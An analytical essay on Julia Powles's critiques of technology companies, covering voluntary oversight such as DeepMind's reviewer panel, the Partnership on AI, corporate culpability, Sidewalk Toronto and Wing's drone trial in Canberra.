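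Some fairness researchers now raise the essay's third question too. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) has a section on the option not to use AI, which calls for revising the narrative that its use is inevitable. The essay was right that fairness work is insufficient, but its claim that such work is a diversion is unproven as a general rule. Much seems to depend on who can act on a bad result. Amsterdam's officials were willing to stop. Black and colleagues found that at US lenders, the fair lending team can recommend a less discriminatory model, but an executive can decide that it is not worth the cost.

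### The case against voluntary oversight

Powles also criticises voluntary oversight, meaning the principles, boards and reviewers that a company chooses for itself and can drop. She argues that reviewers chosen by a company seldom oppose it, that good intentions are not binding, and that companies disclose what the law requires. If so, a company's ethics programme cannot replace legal duties, and it may delay them by convincing governments that someone is already overseeing the company.

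DeepMind gave Powles a test case of voluntary oversight during the dispute over the Royal Free's patient records. In 2016 its health division appointed nine public figures as Independent Reviewers, including Richard Horton, editor of the *Lancet*, and the former MP Julian Huppert, who was chair. The panel could examine the division's work and publish an annual report.

The reviewers were more critical than one would expect from Powles's argument. In July 2017 they faulted the original Royal Free agreement for being unclear and told DeepMind to engage more with the public. In June 2018 they warned, much as Powles and Hodson had, that the company could gain excessive monopoly power, and they pressed it to explain its business model and its relationship with Google. DeepMind welcomed the scrutiny. It had begun to publish its contracts with hospitals, and it said it was still developing a business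 model.

The panel had no power to insist on a better answer. Five months after the second report, DeepMind announced that Streams would move to Google Health, and the panel ended. The company said the panel had been set up for a British organisation and was unlikely to suit a global one. There is no evidence that DeepMind closed the panel because of its criticism, but the reviewers had asked how independent the health division was from Google, and they lost their role when Google took the division over. The case is therefore evidence against the premise that reviewers chosen by a company stay quiet, and strong evidence for the premise that a company's commitments do not bind it.

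The record on disclosure is mixed. Powles and Hodson obtained key documents about the hospital deal through freedom of information law, and Amsterdam released versions of its welfare model in response to a public records request. DeepMind published its later contracts without being forced to, though only after months of bad publicity. Public pressure can evidently achieve some of what Powles wants law to achieve. Johnson and colleagues found that owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems they studied, while the cases that went through courts or government bodies took much longer. In Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours securing a settlement over an algorithm that had cut people's home care benefits.

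The lending interviews are the best evidence for her preference for law. Every interviewee who worked at a lender covered by the discrimination rules described a dedicated unit for complying with them. One outside specialist said that nobody does the work out of "the good and kindness of their heart". Another saw no regular bias testing in insurance and thought companies there would do it only if required. Regular examinations, in which officials inspect a lender whether or not anyone has complained, drove the lenders more than the prospect of lawsuits did.

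Even so, companies did roughly what the examiners checked. Lenders mostly tested for disparities by race and sex because that seemed to satisfy regulators, although the law also covers other characteristics. A government can also withdraw its oversight. After the interviews, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed liability for unjustified disparities from its main lending regulation, although courts have consistently read the underlying statute as prohibiting them. Legal duties are harder to end than a panel of reviewers, but they depend on a regulator who wants to enforce them.

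### The Partnership on AI and the Carnegie Council talk

Voluntary oversight can also be industry-wide. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice with charities and academics. DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman was one of its first two chairs. At the Carnegie Council, Powles cited the partnership as an example of a "procedural" diversion, in which people focus on who takes part and never reach a decision.

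She thought the reasoning behind such bodies was contradictory. Government regulation is distrusted partly because companies lobby governments, yet a multi-stakeholder body includes the lobbyists. She also rejected the claim that governments cannot regulate AI because they do not build it, since they regulate cars and drugs without making them. She predicted, based on the history of internet governance, that the Partnership would produce only "the self-canceling noise of participation".

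Later events partly support her prediction. The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, saying that it had seen no change in the attitudes of the member companies. But in 2019 the Partnership had published a report that opposed using existing risk assessment tools to decide whom to detain before trial. That was a substantive position, so her prediction was too sweeping. However, those tools were not central to the business of the Partnership's founding companies, and a body can more easily criticise a product that its main backers do not depend on.

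The rest of the talk was about power. Powles said the speakers had discussed AI all day without mentioning the companies leading its development. She objected to computer scientists holding half-time posts at technology companies, which she thought people would find very difficult to accept in health research. She also criticised her own side for what she called the "chapter 10 problem", after books that describe a problem for nine chapters and then offer a feeble solution in the last.

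### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company displays ethical concern to fend off regulation. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned that critics who see ethics only as corporate public relations may also dismiss moral philosophy, and then lose the means of explaining what the companies are doing wrong. In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (2022), Gijs van Maanen argued that the remedy for ineffective principles is an ethics that deals openly with political conflict.

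Most of Powles's case still stands after this reply, because she objects to commitments that nobody can enforce. One can think that DeepMind's reviewers reasoned well about ethics and still object that the company could get rid of them. In their essay, Powles and Nissenbaum themselves make a moral argument about what people should build, and they call for a wider ethical debate.

Bietti's warning applies more to the Carnegie Council talk, particularly to what Powles said about superintelligence, the prospect of AI far more capable than people. She listed "philosophical abstractions" as a diversion and compared some of them to parlour games, but made an exception for philosophical questions that affect what rules we should make. She was less careful about superintelligence, which she called a subject for those with "the luxury to be concerned about such matters". She suggested that it appeals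 because nobody has to be proved right within their own lifetime. These remarks are about the people who worry, not whether the danger is real, so she treated the question as a distraction without first showing that it is a bad one.

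## Lawlessness and inevitability in the work on Big Tech

The UWA Tech & Policy Lab says that the tech industry is lawless, by which it means that no country has "laws, policies, and institutions to effectively govern the tech ecosystem". It says that we have let companies such as Google, Facebook and Uber operate in a "state of exception", a term from political theory for a time when a ruler suspends ordinary law.

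The definition depends heavily on the word "effectively". Without it the claim would be plainly false, and with it any harm that a technology company causes could count as proof. The claim is easier to test if one separates three things it may mean:

- *Missing law*: no rule covers what the company does.
- *Unenforced law*: a rule covers it, but nobody applies the rule.
- *Weak penalties*: regulators apply the rule, but breaking it still pays.

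Privacy, competition and consumer law already apply to the technology industry, so law is not missing from the industry as a whole. The University of Western Australia's *ACCC vs Big Tech* describes how Australia's consumer regulator has sued Google, Apple and Facebook's parent company, Meta, for misleading conduct. The regulator relied on a short, general prohibition that dates from 1974 and applies to any other business too. In Britain, the ICO applied ordinary data protection law to the DeepMind deal. These cases are also evidence against a literal "state of exception".

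There is better evidence that penalties are weak. In 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million and Google nearly €3 billion, according to Open Forum's *Big tech behaving badly*. Whether such fines deter a company depends on how much the conduct earned and how often regulators catch it. Suppose a practice earns €100 million and regulators punish one such practice in four. A €300 million fine would then cost the company an average of €75 million per practice, so breaking the law would still be profitable.

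Some companies refuse to pay fines at all, as the message board 4chan did under Britain's Online Safety Act. On Target's *Fines alone won’t stop big tech behaving badly. Here’s what might work* reports this refusal and cites research that found monitoring and better-resourced regulators work better than fines alone. That finding supports the lab's decision to include institutions in its definition, since a country can have good laws but too few people to apply them.

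### When is a company at fault?

Courts may punish a company more heavily if it meant to break the law or knew it was doing so. But in a large company, knowledge is scattered among the staff. Suppose one team designs a phone's location settings, another writes the explanation that users see, and a third sells advertising that uses the data. Together, they could mislead users without anyone in the company intending to.

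Powles addressed corporate fault in *The Corporate Culpability of Big Tech* (2023), a chapter in the legal collection *The Culpable Corporate Mind*. Her profile at The Conversation, a site for articles by academics, describes a project on "the paradox of Big Tech's small liabilities for systemic misconduct", with Uber and Facebook as its main cases. The book's editor, the law professor Elise Bant, argues in *'Systems Intentionality'* (2024) that a company shows its state of mind through its actual systems, policies and practices. On this view, a court could infer from a company's continued use of a misleading design that it intended to mislead people, without first finding a guilty employee.

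The case over Google's location tracking shows how fault can affect a penalty. In 2021 Australia's Federal Court found that Google had misled some Android users about location data. *Privacy erosion by design* (2021), an article on the Australian Privacy Foundation's website, called for a heavy penalty. It noted that the court had begun to impose larger penalties on highly culpable companies, sometimes more than the regulator had sought. In 2022 the court ordered Google to pay A$60 million, which was large for a penalty under Australian consumer law but small for Google.

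But heavier penalties may not be the best remedy. *The Challenge of Holding Big Business Accountable*, a law review article, points out that scattered knowledge makes it hard for investigators to detect fault. It recommends changing directors' duties to oversee their companies, and refusing to enforce contract terms that stop customers from suing together. These proposals apply to big business of every kind. *The Culpable Corporate Mind* also includes a chapter on the casino company Crown Resorts, according to the bookseller Akademika's listing, so the difficulty of blaming a company for what its systems do is evidently not limited to technology.

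### Sidewalk Toronto

Governments can also give up powers they already have. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a development corporation created by three levels of Canadian government, chose Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs to help plan Quayside, a 12-acre site. *Urbanism Under Google* (Goodman and Powles, 2019) covers the project's first 18 months. It draws on the contracts, Sidewalk's published proposal, a report by Ontario's auditor general, press investigations and correspondence with a board member who had resigned.

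The contracts provide their best evidence. Waterfront Toronto had told bidders that the deal would not be exclusive, then signed agreements that stopped it from considering other developers for the whole 880-acre eastern waterfront. Its board had only days to study the first agreement, which the parties kept secret for nine and a half months. In February 2019, press leaks revealed that Sidewalk hoped to finance a rail line across the larger area in return for a share of property taxes.

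Goodman and Powles expected the finished district to weaken public control further. Sidewalk planned for the district to run on a "digital layer" of sensors, cameras and software. If Sidewalk's software held the data on kerbside parking, for example, the city would have to use the company's system, on the company's terms, to enforce its own parking rules. Goodman and Powles call this privatization, because a company takes over public decisions. They also warn of "platformization", in which city services become separate market transactions, and "domination", in which the city can no longer manage without the company.

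One of their precedents is Google Fiber, the company's broadband business, which tried burying cables in shallow trenches in Louisville, Kentucky. It left in 2019, with streets cracked and cables exposed, and paid US$3.84 million for repairs. The case shows the harm a company can do by leaving a place that depends on it, which is a different danger from staying and dominating.

Sidewalk answered worries about data by proposing an independent trust that would treat every request to use the district's data, including Sidewalk's, on the same terms. It also said it had consulted about 20,000 people. Goodman and Powles objected that the trust would place no limits on how much data anyone could collect. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner who was advising the company, resigned within days of the proposal. She said Sidewalk had broken a promise to remove identifying details from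 all data at the source.

The authors suggested that the city could run any data trust itself, demand an independent review of each service and follow its ordinary purchasing rules, but they suspected that it was already too late for such fixes. They preferred that cities work with private partners without giving any one company a central role.

The Toronto project gives some support to the idea that law was missing, since the auditor general found that Ontario had no policy framework for such a project. But existing rules also failed. Waterfront Toronto's funding agreements barred it from awarding contracts above $75,000 without competition, yet the deal allowed Sidewalk to choose suppliers without it. Freedom of information law did not cover Waterfront Toronto. In *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable*, Botero Arcila (2025) treats the law as part of the problem, though she also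 says smart-city projects improve services and produce data that help policymakers learn.

Much of *Urbanism Under Google* is about a district that was never built. In October 2019 Waterfront Toronto confined the project to the original 12 acres, and Sidewalk dropped its data trust. The company withdrew in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty from the pandemic. Bianca Wylie, a leading critic of the project, argued in *In Toronto, Google’s Attempt to Privatize Government Fails—For Now* that this explanation ignored years of public involvement. The pandemic cannot explain the October 2019 concessions, so opposition had probably already made the project smaller and less attractive to Sidewalk. It is unknown whether opposition alone would have ended the project.

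### Google's drones in Canberra

Wing, a drone delivery company owned by Google's parent company, held its first trial in a residential suburb at Bonython, Canberra, from July 2018 to February 2019. It delivered coffee, snacks and small household goods to 164 testers in a suburb of about 4,000 people. In *Resisting technological inevitability*, Zenz and Powles (2024) studied the trial using public statements, evidence to a parliamentary inquiry and 1,119 pages of government documents that residents had obtained under freedom of information law.

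They argue that the inevitability narrative led officials to stop governing. Wing and the government of the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) presented drones as something the city needed, should want or already had. Wing said in its publicity that the question was "not if drones will be a part of our future" but how to manage them. Officials who believe this have little reason to ask whether residents want the service.

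The documents show a retreat by the territory government. In January 2018 its officials listed 15 risks, including noise, loss of privacy and harm to wildlife, and noted which level of government should handle each. By February 2019 the government was telling the inquiry that its role went little further than issuing temporary licences for the use of public land. It relied on Wing's own noise measurements. It told the inquiry about wildlife research Wing had commissioned, but left out its own ecologists' view that the research was not a sufficient basis for the trial.

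The reason for the retreat is less certain. Few officials said outright that drones were inevitable, and the authors often infer that belief from milder language. The same documents are full of hopes for investment and for Canberra's reputation as an innovative city. A government may defer to a company because it fears the company will go elsewhere, even if it doesn't think the technology is inevitable.

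Wing said its service would save people time and money and reduce traffic and emissions. It says its cameras cannot point or zoom at objects on the ground and that, in practice, people are not recognisable while a drone is on its way. Residents formed a group called Bonython Against Drones within a month of the launch. The inquiry's chair asked the group's convenor whether people would accept drones that were quiet, safe and subject to privacy law. He said no, because Wing planned so many more flights that they would cancel out any reduction in noise.

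The group collected 1,043 signatures against the trial and reported that 80% of the residents it spoke to were opposed. Wing said that only 40% of the feedback it received was negative. Neither percentage comes from a neutral survey, since the campaigners and the company each collected their own.

Bonython also provides the best evidence of unenforced law. Australia's aviation safety regulator considered only physical safety, and the territory government said drone regulation was a federal matter. The federal infrastructure department was responsible for aircraft noise but thought its regulations exempted drones. The residents' group, which included a retired aviation law expert, made a detailed case that the department had misread its existing regulations. The department then changed its position and reviewed the rules.

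The inquiry achieved less. It received 151 written submissions and recommended better information for the public, more cooperation between governments and a study of wildlife before and after deliveries began, which had not appeared when Zenz and Powles wrote. They want governments to decide whether a service is in the public interest before working out how to accommodate it, and not to treat silence as consent. They also warn against relying on residents to do a regulator's job. They attribute the lack of a comparable campaign in Logan, Queensland, to local circumstances and do not accept it as evidence of approval.

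Zenz and Powles write that Bonython's resistance "falsifies the logic of inevitability". They take the end of the trial, a few weeks before Wing's licence expired, as a sign that the suburb had beaten the company. But Wing opened a commercial service in northern Canberra two months later and stayed until 2023, when it said it could not find a suitable shopping centre to operate from. It expanded in Queensland and Melbourne, then ended all its Australian deliveries in January 2026. Nelson (2026), in *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations*, quotes the company as saying it wanted to concentrate on growing demand in the United States.

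Wing's departure shows that officials in Canberra and Logan were wrong to treat its service as a settled part of their cities' future. But it is poor evidence that resistance can stop the technology in general, because commercial reasons seem to have mattered more in 2026 and Wing plans to serve more than 250 Walmart stores in the United States.

### What Powles supports

Powles does not oppose all AI. She was third of four authors on a paper about how researchers should build AI, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading AI conference. *Position: We Need Responsible, Application-Driven AI Research* (Hartman, Ong and colleagues, 2025) proposes three stages. Researchers first form a team that includes people with knowledge of the problem and the communities affected. They then examine the relevant law, ethics and hidden assumptions, and agree on what would count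 as success. Finally, they test the system step by step and train others to continue the work.

For a program that predicts crop yields, this would mean involving farmers before choosing a method and asking about effects that accuracy scores don't measure, such as whether the program could help larger businesses take over smallholders' land. The authors cite Powles's earlier writing for the advice to ask whether AI is the right solution at all.

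The "testbeds" they support are mainly digital environments where researchers can find hazards before exposing the public, whereas in Toronto and Canberra Powles objected to companies using cities as test sites. They also compare AI with medicines, which need testing before and after they go on sale. The Bonython trial had no agreed measures of success and no evaluation plan.

The paper is weaker on enforcement. Hartman and colleagues criticise "responsible AI" for failing to specify who is responsible, for what and to whom. Their own method sets out whom researchers should consult, but it doesn't give those people the power to stop a project. Using it would also be voluntary, except where funders or existing laws require parts of it. So Powles's objection to voluntary oversight applies here too, although university researchers usually have less to gain from ignoring criticism than a large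 company does.

The authors also reply to people who would rather pursue artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks. They warn that very large models are hard to explain and that a defect in one can spread to every product that uses it. These are reasons for caution, but they do not refute the computer scientist Rich Sutton's view, which the authors cite, that general methods with more computing power have historically outperformed systems that rely on human expertise.

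Powles's interest in education is newer. Her UCLA School of Law profile lists a forthcoming chapter, "AI, Education, and World-Building", in an Oxford handbook on generative AI. In 2023 and 2024 she sat on the expert panel for an Australian parliamentary inquiry into generative AI in education, and in 2024 and 2025 she advised UWA on generative AI.

UWA's record of her career lists several other government appointments. From 2022 to 2024 she served on the advisory committee for Australia's National Robotics Strategy and the National AI Centre's think tank on responsible AI. She was on the Attorney-General's reference group on copyright and AI from 2024 to 2025. From 2023 to 2025 she was also an independent member of the committee overseeing Western Australia's privacy and information-sharing reforms.

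Her appointments to these committees are compatible with her attack on the Partnership on AI, which was founded by the companies it discussed. Governments appointed the committees and could turn their advice into law. The career record lists her appointments but not what she recommended or whether anyone followed it.

### What the lab produced

The lab's work was broader than Powles's writing on Google. The table sorts the lab's main projects by their closest origin, based on the UCLA bibliography and the university's announcements.

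| Project or output | Closest origin | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Drone policy work, from 2020, and the Bonython study (2024) | Powles | Google's expansion and the inevitability narrative |
| *The Corporate Culpability of Big Tech* (2023) | Powles | Company accountability; also fits Minderoo's lawlessness theme |
| Policy work on privacy reform, government data sharing and online abuse (by 2021) | Powles | Control of personal data and platforms' power |
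| Responsible, application-driven AI paper (2025) | Powles | Whether to build a system; led by Australia's national science agency |
| *Getting Ahead of the Game* (2022), on athlete data | Alderson | Sports monitoring; also fits Minderoo's workers' theme |
| Principles on athlete information (2023) | Alderson | Sports monitoring |
| Artificial video made from motion-capture data (2022) | Alderson | Machine learning for movement analysis |
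| Outside projects on private and public law remedies (announced 2020) | Minderoo's programme | Lawlessness theme |
| Australia–India project (2023–25) | Minderoo's programme | Technology governance in the Indian Ocean region; government-funded |

The divisions are rough because Powles designed much of Minderoo's programme, so a project that follows it may also follow her ideas. The athlete projects combine Alderson's subject with a question from the DeepMind case, namely who should control intimate data about people's bodies. *Getting Ahead of the Game* covered the four football codes, netball, cricket and basketball, and the lab treated professional sport as a workplace. But clubs and sporting bodies often collect the data, not only technology giants. The motion-capture paper is furthest from Powles's earlier arguments, although she co-wrote it.

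### Effects on law and policy

The lab's best-documented policy result came from sport. It partnered with the Australian Institute of Sport, and in 2023 the Australian Sports Commission, the government agency that includes the institute, published principles on athlete information. Powles and Alderson contributed to the principles, which set out best practice but are not legislation.

In 2021 the University of Western Australia said that the lab had "successfully motivated a wholesale pivot" in national drone policy, from promoting the industry to coordinating rules on amenity, security, safety and privacy. The university had an interest in the lab's success, and it cited no government document crediting the lab. Zenz and Powles credit the residents of Bonython for the federal review of drone noise.

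The High Court of Australia cited *The Culpable Corporate Mind* in a 2024 judgment, *Productivity Partners v ACCC*, according to the bookseller Akademika. Akademika's notice refers to the book as a whole, so it does not show that the judges relied on Powles's chapter.
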